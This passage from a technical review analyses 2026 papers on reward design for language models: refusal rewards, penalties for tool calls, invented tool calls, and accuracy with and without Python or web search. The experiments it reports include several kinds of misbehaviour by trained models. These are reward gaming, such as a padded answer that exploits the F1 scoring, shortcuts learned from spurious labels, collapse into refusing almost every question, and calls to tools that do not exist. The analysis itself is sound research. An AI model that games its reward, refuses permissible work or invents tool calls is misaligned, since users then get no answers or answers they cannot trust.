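| Start and refusal reward | Refused | Correct | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations, none | 1.7% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
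| No demonstrations, fixed at 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No demonstrations, AWA-RL | 24.6% | 45.9% | 59.1% |
| Demonstrations, none | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| Demonstrations, fixed at 0.2 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| Demonstrations, fixed at 0.6 | 42.1% | 43.8% | 75.0% |
| Demonstrations, AWA-RL | 19.2% | 52.9% | 66.2% |

The AWA-RL rows use γ = 0.2, which the researchers found to give the best balance.

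The collapse at a refusal reward of 0.05 is surprising, because a reward that small should favour refusing only when the chance of success is below 5%. The likely cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If fifteen of sixteen attempts are wrong and one is a refusal, the refusal gets an advantage of +3.87 whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.5. A correct answer in its place would get the same advantage. As refusals become more common, fewer attempts remain that could find the right answer and outweigh them. AWA-RL's correction can stop this by making the refusal reward negative, which ranks a refusal below a wrong answer even after dividing by the standard deviation.

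After training on demonstrations, AWA-RL's advantage over a fixed refusal reward was smaller but still useful. Compared with no refusal reward, AWA-RL raised refusals by 18.0 points and lowered correct answers by 2.3 points, while a fixed reward of 0.2 raised refusals by 22.7 points and lowered correct answers by 6.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding unanswerable questions to the training data instead of changing the reward. When these made up 30% of the training questions, the model without demonstrations refused excessively, declining 52.2% of the test questions, while the model with demonstrations declined only 1.8%.

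AWA-RL also has a reward for citations that directly encourages searching, so the refusal reward is not the only incentive to search. The model has to cite the documents behind its answer, and a language model judges whether they cover every step of the reasoning. This score has a weight of 3 in the update, compared with 2 for the answer or refusal, and the penalty for irrelevant citations has a weight of 1.

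### Four cases of memory and retrieval

A refusal reward based on overall success does not distinguish poor memory from poor search results. Feng, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KbSD*, estimate the two separately. Memory counts as reliable if at least 60% of the model's sampled answers without retrieval are right. Retrieval counts as good if a score for how well the evidence supports an answer reaches 0.5. Each training question then falls into one of four cases:

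| Memory | Retrieval | Behaviour to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Good | Combine the two |
| Unreliable | Good | Rely on the retrieved evidence |
| Reliable | Poor | Rely on memory |
| Unreliable | Poor | Refuse |

When its memory is unreliable, the model has to search before it can tell whether to use the evidence or refuse. A refusal is therefore justified only after a search, a condition that a plain error penalty does not impose.

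The training combines GRPO with demonstrations the model produces for itself. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a hint containing the reliability estimates and the intended behaviour. The other copy, the student, receives only the question and learns to match the teacher's token choices. This shows the student how to inspect evidence and reach a decision, whereas a reward at the end only scores the result.

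How the student learns to match the teacher depends on the case. For refusals, it learns to reproduce the full variety of the teacher's reasoning, since there are many sensible ways to conclude that the evidence is insufficient. Where memory and retrieval are both reliable, training instead discourages the student from writing anything the teacher would be unlikely to write. The other two cases mix both methods.

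The reward gives points for a correct answer, valid tool use and the intended behaviour, and deducts points for refusing in any of the three cases where the model should answer. This deduction discourages lazy refusal, so it is the opposite of a penalty for guessing.

The reported results do not show whether the balance worked. Feng and colleagues measure unreliability as 100% minus the sum of the refusal rate and the answer score (F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer). Averaged over nine question sets, unreliability for the 7-billion-parameter model was 41.2%, compared with 58.0% for an earlier method with the same four cases but no teacher, and 69.3% for Search-R1. But this measure counts every refusal as reliable, even when the model could have answered the question, so a model that refused everything would have an unreliability of 0%.

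Two of their examples show a good and a bad side of this behaviour. In one, the model searched four times for the answer to an unanswerable question about a conductor and the Danish royal family, considered a candidate and then said that it did not know. In the other, a question about an Australian submarine practically contained its own answer, but the model searched ten times before giving it.

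### A bonus where the tool helps

Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVision*, also test the model before training, but use the results to decide where tool use should earn a bonus. Their 8-billion-parameter vision model can write code to crop images, read text, find objects and count them. After fine-tuning it on 4,057 examples, they sorted the questions for reinforcement learning in paired trials:

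1. The model answers each question sixteen times with the tools disabled. If it is right at most eight times, the question becomes a candidate for the bonus.
2. The model tries each candidate eight more times with the tools available but optional.
3. If at least two attempts with a tool are right and at most one without a tool is right, a correct answer with a tool earns a bonus of 0.5 in training.
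4. If exactly one attempt with a tool is right, the bonus is 0.2.

The training set also includes questions that the model got right nine to fifteen times without tools, and these carry no bonus. The researchers left out questions that the model always solved without tools and hard questions where tools did not clearly help. The final set had 8,460 questions with the larger bonus, 6,481 with the smaller one and 9,980 with none. A correct answer earns 1, and each call after the sixth lowers the reward by 0.05.

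As Mao and colleagues point out, the raw reward does not penalise an answer given without a tool, but training can still discourage one because the algorithm compares attempts at the same question. Suppose that on a question with a bonus of 0.5, five of eight attempts are right with a tool, one is right without a tool and two are wrong. Leaving aside the small reward for correct formatting, the mean reward is 1.06. The correct answer without a tool earns 1, which is below the mean, so training makes it less likely.

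Subtracting 0.5 from every reward leaves these comparisons unchanged. A correct answer then earns 1 with a tool and 0.5 without one, and any wrong answer earns −0.5. On these questions, the bonus therefore works like deducting 0.5 for any answer given without a tool and 0.5 for a wrong answer after a tool call. The model is seldom reliable without tools on the selected questions, so the deduction for not using one applies mostly where memory, or in this case unaided vision, is weak. Unlike a penalty for wrong guesses, the bonus gives no credit for a sensible tool call that ends in a wrong answer.

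The researchers compared this design with a bonus of 0.2 on every question. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three of their tests and the average for their seven main ones:

| Training | Fine visual detail (V*) | Text in images (OCRBench) | Real-world scenes (MME-RealWorld-CN) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 77.0 | 78.2 | 54.4 | 70.6 |
| Same bonus on every question | 77.0 | 81.7 | 50.6 | 70.7 |
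| Bonus based on paired trials | 85.9 | 85.1 | 68.7 | 78.1 |

Without a bonus, the model stopped using tools while its total reward kept rising. With a uniform bonus, it made more pointless calls, such as redisplaying the unchanged image. With the selective bonus, it used the text-reading tool on 84% of the OCRBench questions and the counting tool on every question in a counting test.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of selecting questions, because the selective design also raised the bonus from 0.2 to 0.5 on a third of them. The paired trials can also assign the larger bonus to a question that the model answers more reliably without tools, such as one it gets right in eight of sixteen attempts without them but only two of eight with them. The labels also stay fixed during training, and Wei and colleagues suspected that this was the weakness of their own knowledge labels.

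### Where the wrong answers went

A model can give fewer wrong answers by answering more questions correctly or by refusing more often. The next table shows the change in percentage points relative to a similar model trained without the refusal reward. For ToolVision, the comparison model was trained with the same bonus on every question. The TruthRL row is for Llama with documents, the BAPO row is for the 3-billion-parameter model, and the AWA-RL row is for the model with demonstrations.

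| Method | Wrong | Correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | −28.9 | −7.8 | +36.7 |
| BAPO | −16.5 | −0.3 | +16.8 |
| AWA-RL | −15.7 | −2.3 | +18.0 |
| ToolVision | −7.4 | +7.4 | not measured |

In these comparisons, TruthRL, BAPO and AWA-RL taught models to refuse more often. The additional refusals replaced wrong answers and some correct ones, with no overall gain in correct answers. That can be a good result, especially for BAPO, which lost almost no correct answers, but it is not evidence that the penalty made the models look things up. TruthRL and the confidence targets could not have taught searching, because their models had no search tool. KbSD's design encourages searching before refusing, but its combined measure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

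The best evidence for teaching tool use comes from ToolVision, which gives a bonus for successful calls rather than a penalty for errors. Its tools process an image that the model already has, so the result may not apply to factual search.

The order of training also seems to matter, because a model that cannot yet search well may earn more reward by refusing than by searching. With a fixed refusal reward of 0.2, AWA-RL's base model gave no correct answers when it started without demonstrations, but answered 48.8% of questions correctly when it had first learned from successful searches. BAPO delays its refusal reward for a similar reason. A penalty for guessing is therefore more likely to make a model search if it can already search well when the penalty begins. A direct test would apply the penalty to such a model and count refusals after a search separately from refusals without one.

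## Experiments on needless calls, misleading cues and invented tools

Training that makes a model call tools more often can also make it call them where they do not help. The model may run code for a sum it can do reliably itself, search because of an irrelevant label on the question, or call a tool that does not exist. Rewarding correct answers does little to prevent this, because a needless call often does not change a correct answer. When no available tool can fulfil a request, an invented call and an honest refusal both receive no reward.

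### How calls multiply when they cost nothing

When only correct answers earn reward and tool calls carry no penalty, even a tiny gain in accuracy makes a call worthwhile. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested this incentive on models that could use a Python interpreter to solve mathematical problems. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on demonstrations and then trained them with a variant of GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. On problems from the AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model's calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem during reinforcement learning.

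The extra calls were not necessarily needless, since some may have contributed to the same model's rise in accuracy on the 2024 AIME, from 10.4% to 40.0% over its whole training. To set an upper limit on reasonable use, the researchers had each fine-tuned model attempt every problem 1,024 times before reinforcement learning, and recorded the largest number of calls in a correct attempt. The trained models exceeded this limit. However, the limit may be too low, because it comes from weaker versions of the models, which may never have solved the problems that take the most calls.

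Changing the reward gave better evidence. In the new version, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and each call in a correct attempt cost 0.05. A correct answer after 16 calls, the maximum, still earned 0.2, so the model could never gain by giving up a right answer to save calls. Zeng and colleagues also raised the number of attempts per problem to 32, which makes it more likely that one of them succeeds with few calls. They started from models already trained on answers alone. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, calls per problem:

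| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, answer only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7 billion, with charge | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32 billion, answer only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32 billion, with charge | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

The paper reports that calls fell by 66.7% for the smaller model and 60.7% for the larger. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the smaller model and rose slightly for the larger. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the four-point drop on the 2024 set is little more than one problem. The appendix gives a more serious reason for doubt. Its 7-billion-parameter runs that vary the settings of the new reward average 4.7 to 5.1 calls, hardly fewer than the 5.1 under the answer-only reward. The paper does not explain why these runs differ from its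 main results.

Zeng and colleagues also looked at whether models call tools where they need them. They sampled 1,024 answers per question without tools to get a close estimate of p, then compared p with the number of calls the model made when it had Python. Calls did not decline as p rose. Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls on average on questions it answered correctly more than 90% of the time without tools, and often made none on questions it answered correctly less than 20% of the time.

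They then tried to correct this with DPO. For questions from the GSM8K training set, they paired a correct attempt that made at most one call against an attempt at the same question that made many. This reduced calls by 82.8% in ReTool-32B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning to use Python, but only by 22.7% in Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy rose by about three points for ReTool-32B and one point for Qwen3-8B. These averages mostly reflect school arithmetic, because GSM8K supplied 1,319 of the 1,379 test questions. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, ReTool-32B's calls fell only from 3.1 to 2.5. Qwen3-8B gained accuracy on GSM8K and AIME 2025, but not on AIME 2024.

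Python may be an easy case for such training. A model that stops using Python can often work through the same calculation in writing, but it cannot work out an obscure date it never learned.

### Charging only for searches the model did not need

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, studied the same problem with a search engine. When they rewarded only correct answers, attempts without a search had nearly disappeared by training step 50. Towards the end of training, the model made about half of its searches after it had found enough evidence. Yet the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

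Their method, SAAS, therefore measures the need for a search again each time a question comes up in training. The model makes eight attempts, four with the search engine and four without. The results determine what a correct answer loses for searching:

| Result of the eight attempts | Deduction from a correct answer |
|---|---|
| At least two of four right without search | 0.05 per search |
| None right without search, at least one right with it | 0.05 per search beyond the fewest in any correct attempt |
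| Anything else | none |

Suppose a question falls in the top row, and the four attempts with the search engine are all correct after 0, 1, 1 and 2 searches. Their rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. SAAS compares these four attempts only with each other, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. As with the small penalties discussed earlier, dividing by the standard deviation turns reward differences of a few hundredths into large differences in advantage.

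Deducting for searches only when the answer is correct preserves the incentive to search on hard questions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time with five searches and 10% of the time from memory. If the five searches reduce the reward by 0.25 on every attempt, searching earns 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 on average, while guessing earns 0.10. If the deduction applies only to correct answers, searching earns 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225 and guessing still earns 0.10. The reward of Zeng and colleagues has the same property.

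The formula has a small loophole, because SAAS measures correctness by word overlap (F1) and makes the deduction only when the overlap is perfect. If the right answer has two words, adding a third lowers the overlap to 0.80 but avoids the deduction. After five searches on a question in the top row, this longer answer earns more than the exact one, which gets only 0.75.

The researchers trained three models on questions from NaturalQuestions and HotpotQA, and tested them on seven sets, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The table shows average accuracy, with searches per question in brackets:

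| Model | Answer reward only | SAAS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 46.5% (2.26) | 45.8% (1.13) |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 50.2% (2.94) | 48.7% (0.97) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 53.6% (2.21) | 52.8% (1.25) |

SAAS cut searches by 43% to 67% and lowered accuracy by about one point, but the models still did not reliably recognize when they could answer without searching. After training on answers alone, all three models searched on every question they could have answered from memory. After SAAS, the 7-billion-parameter model still searched on 46% of these questions and the 3-billion-parameter model on 61%.

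*R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a bonus instead of a deduction. A correct answer earns 1, and the correct attempts with the fewest searches also earn a bonus of twice the variance in the number of searches across all correct attempts, up to a cap. If all correct attempts search equally often, none gets the bonus. The method needs no separate attempts without the search engine, because it treats the fewest searches in any correct attempt as the number the question required.

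That makes it vulnerable to lucky guesses. Suppose three attempts reach the right answer after two searches each, and a fourth guesses it without searching. The variance in the number of searches is 0.75, so before the cap the guess earns 2.5 and each of the others earns 1. SAAS is less vulnerable, because one lucky answer in four attempts without the search engine leads to no deduction. But if every attempt without the search engine fails, and one attempt with access to it guesses correctly without searching, the fewest searches in a correct attempt is zero, and every search on that question incurs a deduction.

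R1-Searcher++ also tries to make searches unnecessary. During training, a separate model rewrites successful searches as reasoning that reaches the answer without searching, and the main model learns to reproduce this text. In the paper's example, the trained model was asked who was president of the United States when Citibank was founded. It searched for the founding year, 1812, and then answered from memory that the president was James Madison.

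On four sets of multi-step questions, the 7-billion-parameter model searched 1.61 times per question and answered 55.2% correctly according to an automated judge. The group's previous system, R1-Searcher, searched 2.30 times and scored 52.9%. Removing parts of the method shows that the bonus accounts for only some of this difference. Without the bonus, searches per question rose from 1.74 to 1.91 on Bamboogle, where accuracy fell by 2.4 points (three questions), and from 2.06 to 2.37 on MuSiQue, where accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Removing the memorisation step barely changed the number of searches but lowered accuracy by 2.0 and 3.4 points.

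### A label that sets off a search

In the experiments so far, models called tools too freely on questions of every kind. A model can also learn to call a tool in response to a feature of the prompt that has nothing to do with whether the tool is useful. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, produced this behaviour deliberately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, which could search the web and run Python, on 500 factual questions from NaturalQuestions and 500 mathematical problems from a set called DeepMath. In each run, they attached the same label to all the factual questions and to none of the mathematical ones. Then they gave the trained model mathematical problems with and without the label and measured how often it searched:

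| Label in training | GSM8K, without → with label | DeepMath, without → with label |
|---|---|---|
| "Source: WEB_INDEX_742" | 0.9% → 40.1% | 2.7% → 22.6% |
| "REFERENCE" | 1.2% → 21.3% | 1.8% → 9.5% |
| Instruction to put the answer between answer tags | 0.0% → 9.5% | 1.7% → 23.4% |

The largest effect was a 39.2-point rise in the search rate on GSM8K, whose school math problems require no search. When the researchers trained the model on the same questions without labels, adding a label at test time changed the search rate by less than two points. The model had therefore learned its response to the labels during training.

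An answer reward allows this because following the label never lowered the model's reward in training. Every labelled question was factual, so searching usually helped, and the model saw no labelled mathematical problems from which it could learn otherwise. When Yang and colleagues attached the answer-tag instruction to some mathematical problems too, the effect weakened. The label still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points when 80% of the labelled questions were factual, but it had no effect when 70% were.

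Accuracy would not reliably have revealed the problem. The model searched over forty times as often on GSM8K problems labelled "WEB_INDEX" as on unlabelled ones, but it scored 83.0% on the labelled problems and 84.4% on the unlabelled ones.

The labels carried no information about whether a question needed a search, but their wording suggested one. When the researchers instead attached code-like labels to the factual questions, such as the header of a programming notebook, searches on mathematical problems rose by at most 3.5 points. Code-like labels on the mathematical problems also did little to make the model run Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts form only for a tool the model has learned to use well. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed flat on mathematical ones. The experiments do not settle this,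 because none combined code-like labels with a model that had learned to use Python well.

To remove the effect, they added a penalty of 0.5 for each needless call. GPT-5 Nano, a small language model, read the question, the tool's name and the input, and classed a call as needless if it judged that a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. With the penalty, the search rate on labelled problems fell to 0.3% or less on both tests. Accuracy on labelled GSM8K problems was about 92%, compared with 82% to 86% without the penalty.

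This penalty is much larger than the 0.05 in SAAS, and it applies whether or not the answer is right. A correct answer after two calls judged needless scores 0, the same as a wrong answer with no needless calls. The results with the penalty cover only mathematical problems, which need almost no searches, so a model that had stopped searching altogether would have done equally well.

Each condition also had only one run of 30 training steps, so the smaller differences between labels may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues tested only labels they had inserted on purpose, but developers could create a similar correlation by accident when they combine datasets with different formatting.

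### Calling tools that do not exist

A model that has learned to respond to certain requests with a tool call may do so even when it has no suitable tool. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) test for this with SimpleToolHalluBench, a benchmark built from 296 tools. For each tool, ChatGPT-4o wrote requests that cannot be fulfilled without it, such as asking for the current time in Park Forest Village, and human reviewers removed those that a model could partly answer from memory. In one test the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both, it should say that the necessary tool is missing. A language model judges whether the response instead invents a tool or misuses the irrelevant one.

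The researchers suspected that training a model to reason at length makes such tool hallucinations more common, and they approached the question through four experiments:

- They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with GRPO on tasks that require reasoning and tool calls. As its task reward rose, so did its hallucination rates on both tests.
- They trained the same model on GSM8K problems, with no tools involved. The hallucination rates rose again, so practice in calling tools cannot be the whole explanation.
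- They compared ordinary models with versions trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode off and on. The reasoning version had the higher rate in every comparison.
- They repeated the tool training without the reasoning step, so that the model called tools directly. The rates rose much less.

The effect varied widely across the comparisons between existing models. With no tools available, the rate was 34.8% for the ordinary Qwen 2.5 model and 74.3% for the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In the same condition, turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised the rate only from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more responses out of 296. With an irrelevant tool present, it raised that model's rate from 36.2% to 56.8%.

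The last of the four experiments provides the most direct evidence about reasoning. The next table shows its results and those of two later attempts to repair the model. The task reward measures performance on ordinary tool tasks.

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Hallucination rate, no tools | Hallucination rate, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
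| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Trained with reasoning, plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Trained with reasoning, then DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the rise in hallucination is most closely associated with reasoning, not with reinforcement learning in general. But the model trained with reasoning also learned the tasks far better, and hallucination rates rise with task reward across all five versions. Success at using tools may therefore have made the model too ready to call them, whether or not it reasoned first. Testing the reasoning model at the point in training when its reward was 0.28 would help separate the two explanations. The GSM8K experiment supports the researchers' view, because that training never rewarded a tool call.

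A general decline in the model's ability to follow instructions seems unlikely to be the cause. The model trained with reasoning scored 59.8% on a standard instruction-following test, down only slightly from 62.4%. It also improved from 13.6% to 23.5% on BFCL's multi-turn tool tasks, so a developer who relied on these tests would have judged the training a success.

The researchers also compared the model's internal states before and after the GSM8K training. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematical problems but fell below 0.75 for requests involving tools, in the early and middle layers. This fits the idea that reasoning training disturbs how the model processes tool requests. But the tool requests were also unlike the training problems, and any other unfamiliar text might show a similar change.

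Neither repair fully worked. Warning the model not to use tools it had not been given made almost no difference. For DPO, the researchers ranked an honest admission above an invented call when the tool was missing, and a correct call above an evasive refusal when the tool was available. DPO cut the hallucination rate with no tools from 90.2% to 55.8%, still well above the original 34.8%, and lowered the task reward by about a quarter.

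Yin and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off between reliability and capability, but a single round of DPO is weak evidence for that. In the Relign experiments, hallucinated calls fell while the share of completed tasks rose, perhaps because the models had first learned from demonstrations what they could do instead of calling a tool.

### Whether penalties for needless calls bring back guessing

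A penalty for tool calls discourages the habit that the rest of the training is meant to build, and the arithmetic shows that it can make guessing worthwhile. Tang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that this happens. Before developing SAAS, they tried a fixed penalty for searches. The model searched far less, its accuracy fell below that of training on answers alone, and training collapsed around step 250. They conclude that the model was avoiding searches it needed.

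The timing of the deductions matters, as it did for refusal rewards. SAAS first trains the model on answers alone and introduces the deductions only when accuracy on held-out questions stops improving. When Tang and colleagues applied them from the start, the 3-billion-parameter model searched less (0.95 times per question instead of 1.13), but its accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%. In another test, they decided which questions need a search only once, based on the model's abilities before training, and accuracy was 42.8%.

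Even the full method seems to have suppressed some useful searches. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy hardly changed on the three sets of single-fact questions, but it fell by 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, which all require several facts. Accuracy on Bamboogle, a much smaller multi-step set, rose by 0.8 points. Tang and colleagues did not count wrong answers given without a search, so it is unclear how many of the new errors were guesses. Some may have occurred because the model stopped after one search when the question needed two.

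A penalty can also encourage guessing if it measures need by the wrong standard. The judge in *Spurious Tool Use* assesses whether a competent model could answer without the tool, but the model in training may be less capable. Suppose it is right 20% of the time from memory and 60% of the time after a search, but the judge labels the search needless. After the 0.50 penalty, the average reward is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 for searching and 0.20 for guessing. SAAS avoids this error by testing the model itself, though four attempts give only a rough estimate. A model that is right 20% of the time will get at least two of four right about 18% of the time, and SAAS will then penalize searches on a question that the model usually gets wrong from memory.

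The guess penalty from the previous section could counteract the deduction for searching. For example, a model might answer a question correctly 30% of the time from memory and 34% of the time after the three searches it needs. If each search lowers the reward for a correct answer by 0.05, searching earns 0.289 on average and guessing earns 0.30. A penalty of 0.3 for a wrong guess reduces the average reward for guessing to 0.09, which makes searching clearly better. On an easy question that the model gets right 95% of the time either way, answering from memory still earns more, 0.935 compared with 0.903 after one search. The experiments in this section did not test this combination.

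When no available tool can fulfil a request, an honest refusal must earn more reward than an invented call, and the training data must include such requests. Based on the label experiments, the data should also mix questions that need a search with similar-looking ones that don't, so that the model loses reward if it relies on appearance.

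## How much tools improve factual and arithmetic accuracy

The image experiments described earlier measured how much a tool helped by taking the difference between the same model's scores with and without it. The same comparison can be made for mathematics and factual questions. Training can widen the difference or raise both scores together.

Zeng and colleagues measured both scores in mathematics for a range of models, with a Python interpreter as the tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares factual error rates with web browsing on and off. The table shows their main results, along with figures from the experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues described earlier. The mathematics scores combine two groups of problems that Zeng and colleagues reported separately, weighted by the number of problems in each.

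| Model | Published | Task and measure | Without tool | With tool | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | April 2026 | School mathematics, correct | 95.3% | 91.5% | Zeng and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | April 2026 | School mathematics, correct | 96.3% | 91.8% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | April 2026 | School mathematics, correct | 85.2% | 83.0% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | April 2026 | School mathematics, correct | 91.6% | 87.5% | Zeng and colleagues |
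| SimpleTIR, 7 billion | April 2026 | School mathematics, correct | 82.0% | 92.0% | Zeng and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | April 2026 | Competition mathematics, correct | 80.2% | 70.0% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | April 2026 | Competition mathematics, correct | 15.6% | 13.8% | Zeng and colleagues |
| SimpleTIR, 7 billion | April 2026 | Competition mathematics, correct | 14.2% | 36.7% | Zeng and colleagues |
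| o3 | August 2025 | Concepts, wrong claims | 5.9% | 4.5% | OpenAI |
| o3 | August 2025 | People and places, wrong claims | 7.9% | 5.1% | OpenAI |
| o3 | August 2025 | Biographies, wrong claims | 24.2% | 5.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | Concepts, wrong claims | 1.1% | 0.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | People and places, wrong claims | 1.4% | 0.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | Biographies, wrong claims | 3.7% | 1.0% | OpenAI |
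| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2025 | Factual questions, correct | 32.1% | 37.7% | Wei and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 2025 | Factual questions, correct | 22.7% | 38.6% | Wei and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Descriptions of people and things, average score | 0.85 | 0.86 | Wu and colleagues |

Web access reduced factual errors in every comparison that measured them. Mathematics scores were often lower with Python, but there are several reasons to doubt that Python itself caused the whole decline.

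### Python on school mathematics

Zeng and colleagues had each model attempt all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set eight times without tools and eight times with an optional Python interpreter. They called a problem simple for a model if the model solved it in at least half of its attempts without tools, and complex otherwise. For six models accessed through an API, access to Python lowered average accuracy on simple problems from 93.2% to 86.4% and raised it on complex ones from 16.4% to 46.0%.

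This method exaggerates both changes through regression to the mean, because the same attempts were used to sort the problems and to measure accuracy without tools. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving every problem. By luck alone, it will get at least four of eight attempts right on about 64% of the problems. It will average 61% on those and 31% on the others. If it tries all of them again, still without tools, both groups will average about 50%. The simple problems will seem to have lost 11 points and the complex ones to have gained 19, although the model has not changed.

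Combining the two groups removes this distortion, because together they contain both the lucky and the unlucky problems. On all 1,319 problems, five of the six models did worse with Python, by 2 to 10 points. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which rose from 36% to 70%. Its score without tools is hard to believe, since a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters scored 77% on the same problems. A technical fault, such as a failure to recognise Claude's answer format, may have caused the low score.

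Another of the researchers' analyses largely avoids regression to the mean by estimating unaided success rates from 1,024 attempts per problem. The typical chance error in such an estimate is at most 1.6 percentage points, compared with up to 18 points for eight attempts. On school and competition problems together, Qwen3-8B gained most from Python where its unaided success rate was between 20% and 40%, and lost accuracy where it was above about 80%. Gemini gained most at success rates between about 10% and 30%. So the way the researchers sorted the problems does not fully explain the pattern of gains on hard problems and losses on easy ones.

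Zeng and colleagues attribute the losses to needless calls, which lengthen the context without adding useful information. This is probably only part of the explanation, because GPT-5.2 made just 0.10 calls per attempt on simple problems, yet its accuracy on them fell by 4.3 points. For calls alone to explain that drop, more than four in ten would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one, even if each call came in a separate attempt. The tool's description or a different answer format may have caused some of the errors in attempts without a call.

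GPT-5.2 also had less than five points to gain on these problems, since it already gets 95.3% right without tools.

### Python on competition mathematics

The researchers repeated the test on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They divided these into simple and complex problems by the same method, so regression to the mean affects the group scores too. For the six API models, Python lowered average accuracy on simple problems from 91.2% to 67.2% and raised it on complex ones from 10.0% to 22.8%. With the groups combined, all six models did worse with Python.

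Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6 each lost only 1 to 3 points overall, which is within the range of chance for so few problems, but GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 48%. A fault in the test setup seems a more likely cause than Python itself, because a model that can solve these problems in writing should still be able to when it has an optional interpreter. Zeng and colleagues removed some problems after requests to the models failed, which left 54 for GPT-5.2, but they do not explain the drop on those 54.

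DeepSeek-R1's results are another reason for doubt. Its accuracy on simple problems fell by 24 points, but it made only 0.13 tool calls per attempt. Even if every call had ruined an otherwise correct attempt, the calls would account for only 13 of those points. Regression to the mean and differences in the prompt could explain some of the rest.

Some evidence suggests that Python helps with harder problems. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on its ten complex problems rose from 5% to 51%. Regression to the mean can't easily explain such a large increase, although ten problems are too few for a reliable estimate. The model's score on the whole set still fell, because its accuracy on the other fifty problems dropped by 21.5 points.

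### Factual errors with browsing on and off

The GPT-5 system card from August 2025 is still useful, even though OpenAI has since released several newer models, because it includes error rates for the same models with and without web access. These are in two charts called *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

The test prompts came from two public collections, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact has prompts for detailed answers about concepts or about particular people, places and other objects, and FActScore has prompts for biographies of notable people. To grade each answer, OpenAI had o3 list the answer's factual claims, look them up on the web in batches of ten, and mark each one true, false or unsure. The error rate is the share of claims that are false, not the share of answers that contain a false claim. If a model gets 1%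 of its claims wrong and the errors are independent, about 39% of answers with fifty claims would contain an error.

Browsing removed about three quarters of the errors in biographies for both GPT-5 Thinking and o3. The reduction on LongFact was smaller, between 24% and 43%. The difference fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation for hallucination, because biographies contain many dates and other arbitrary details.

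The choice of model mattered as much as access to the web. On all three sets of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-4o both made fewer errors without browsing than o3 made with it, even though GPT-4o is an older model that does not reason at length before answering. GPT-4o's lead on biographies was tiny (5.6% compared with 5.7%). Comparing a new model that searches with an old one that does not would therefore overstate the benefit of search.

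The grader may also favour answers based on browsing, because if it finds the same false page as the model, it may mark the false claim as true. The grader's mistakes matter more when the rates are around 1%, and they could partly explain the difference between 1.1% and 0.7%. OpenAI did check a similar grader against human reviewers on claims from ChatGPT conversations, and the grader and the reviewers agreed in 75% of cases. When OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans.

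With browsing enabled, GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong on prompts like those that ChatGPT users write, and o3 got 12.7% wrong. These figures come from another OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. It has no matching results without browsing, so it doesn't show how many errors browsing prevented.

### Newer models and other kinds of fact

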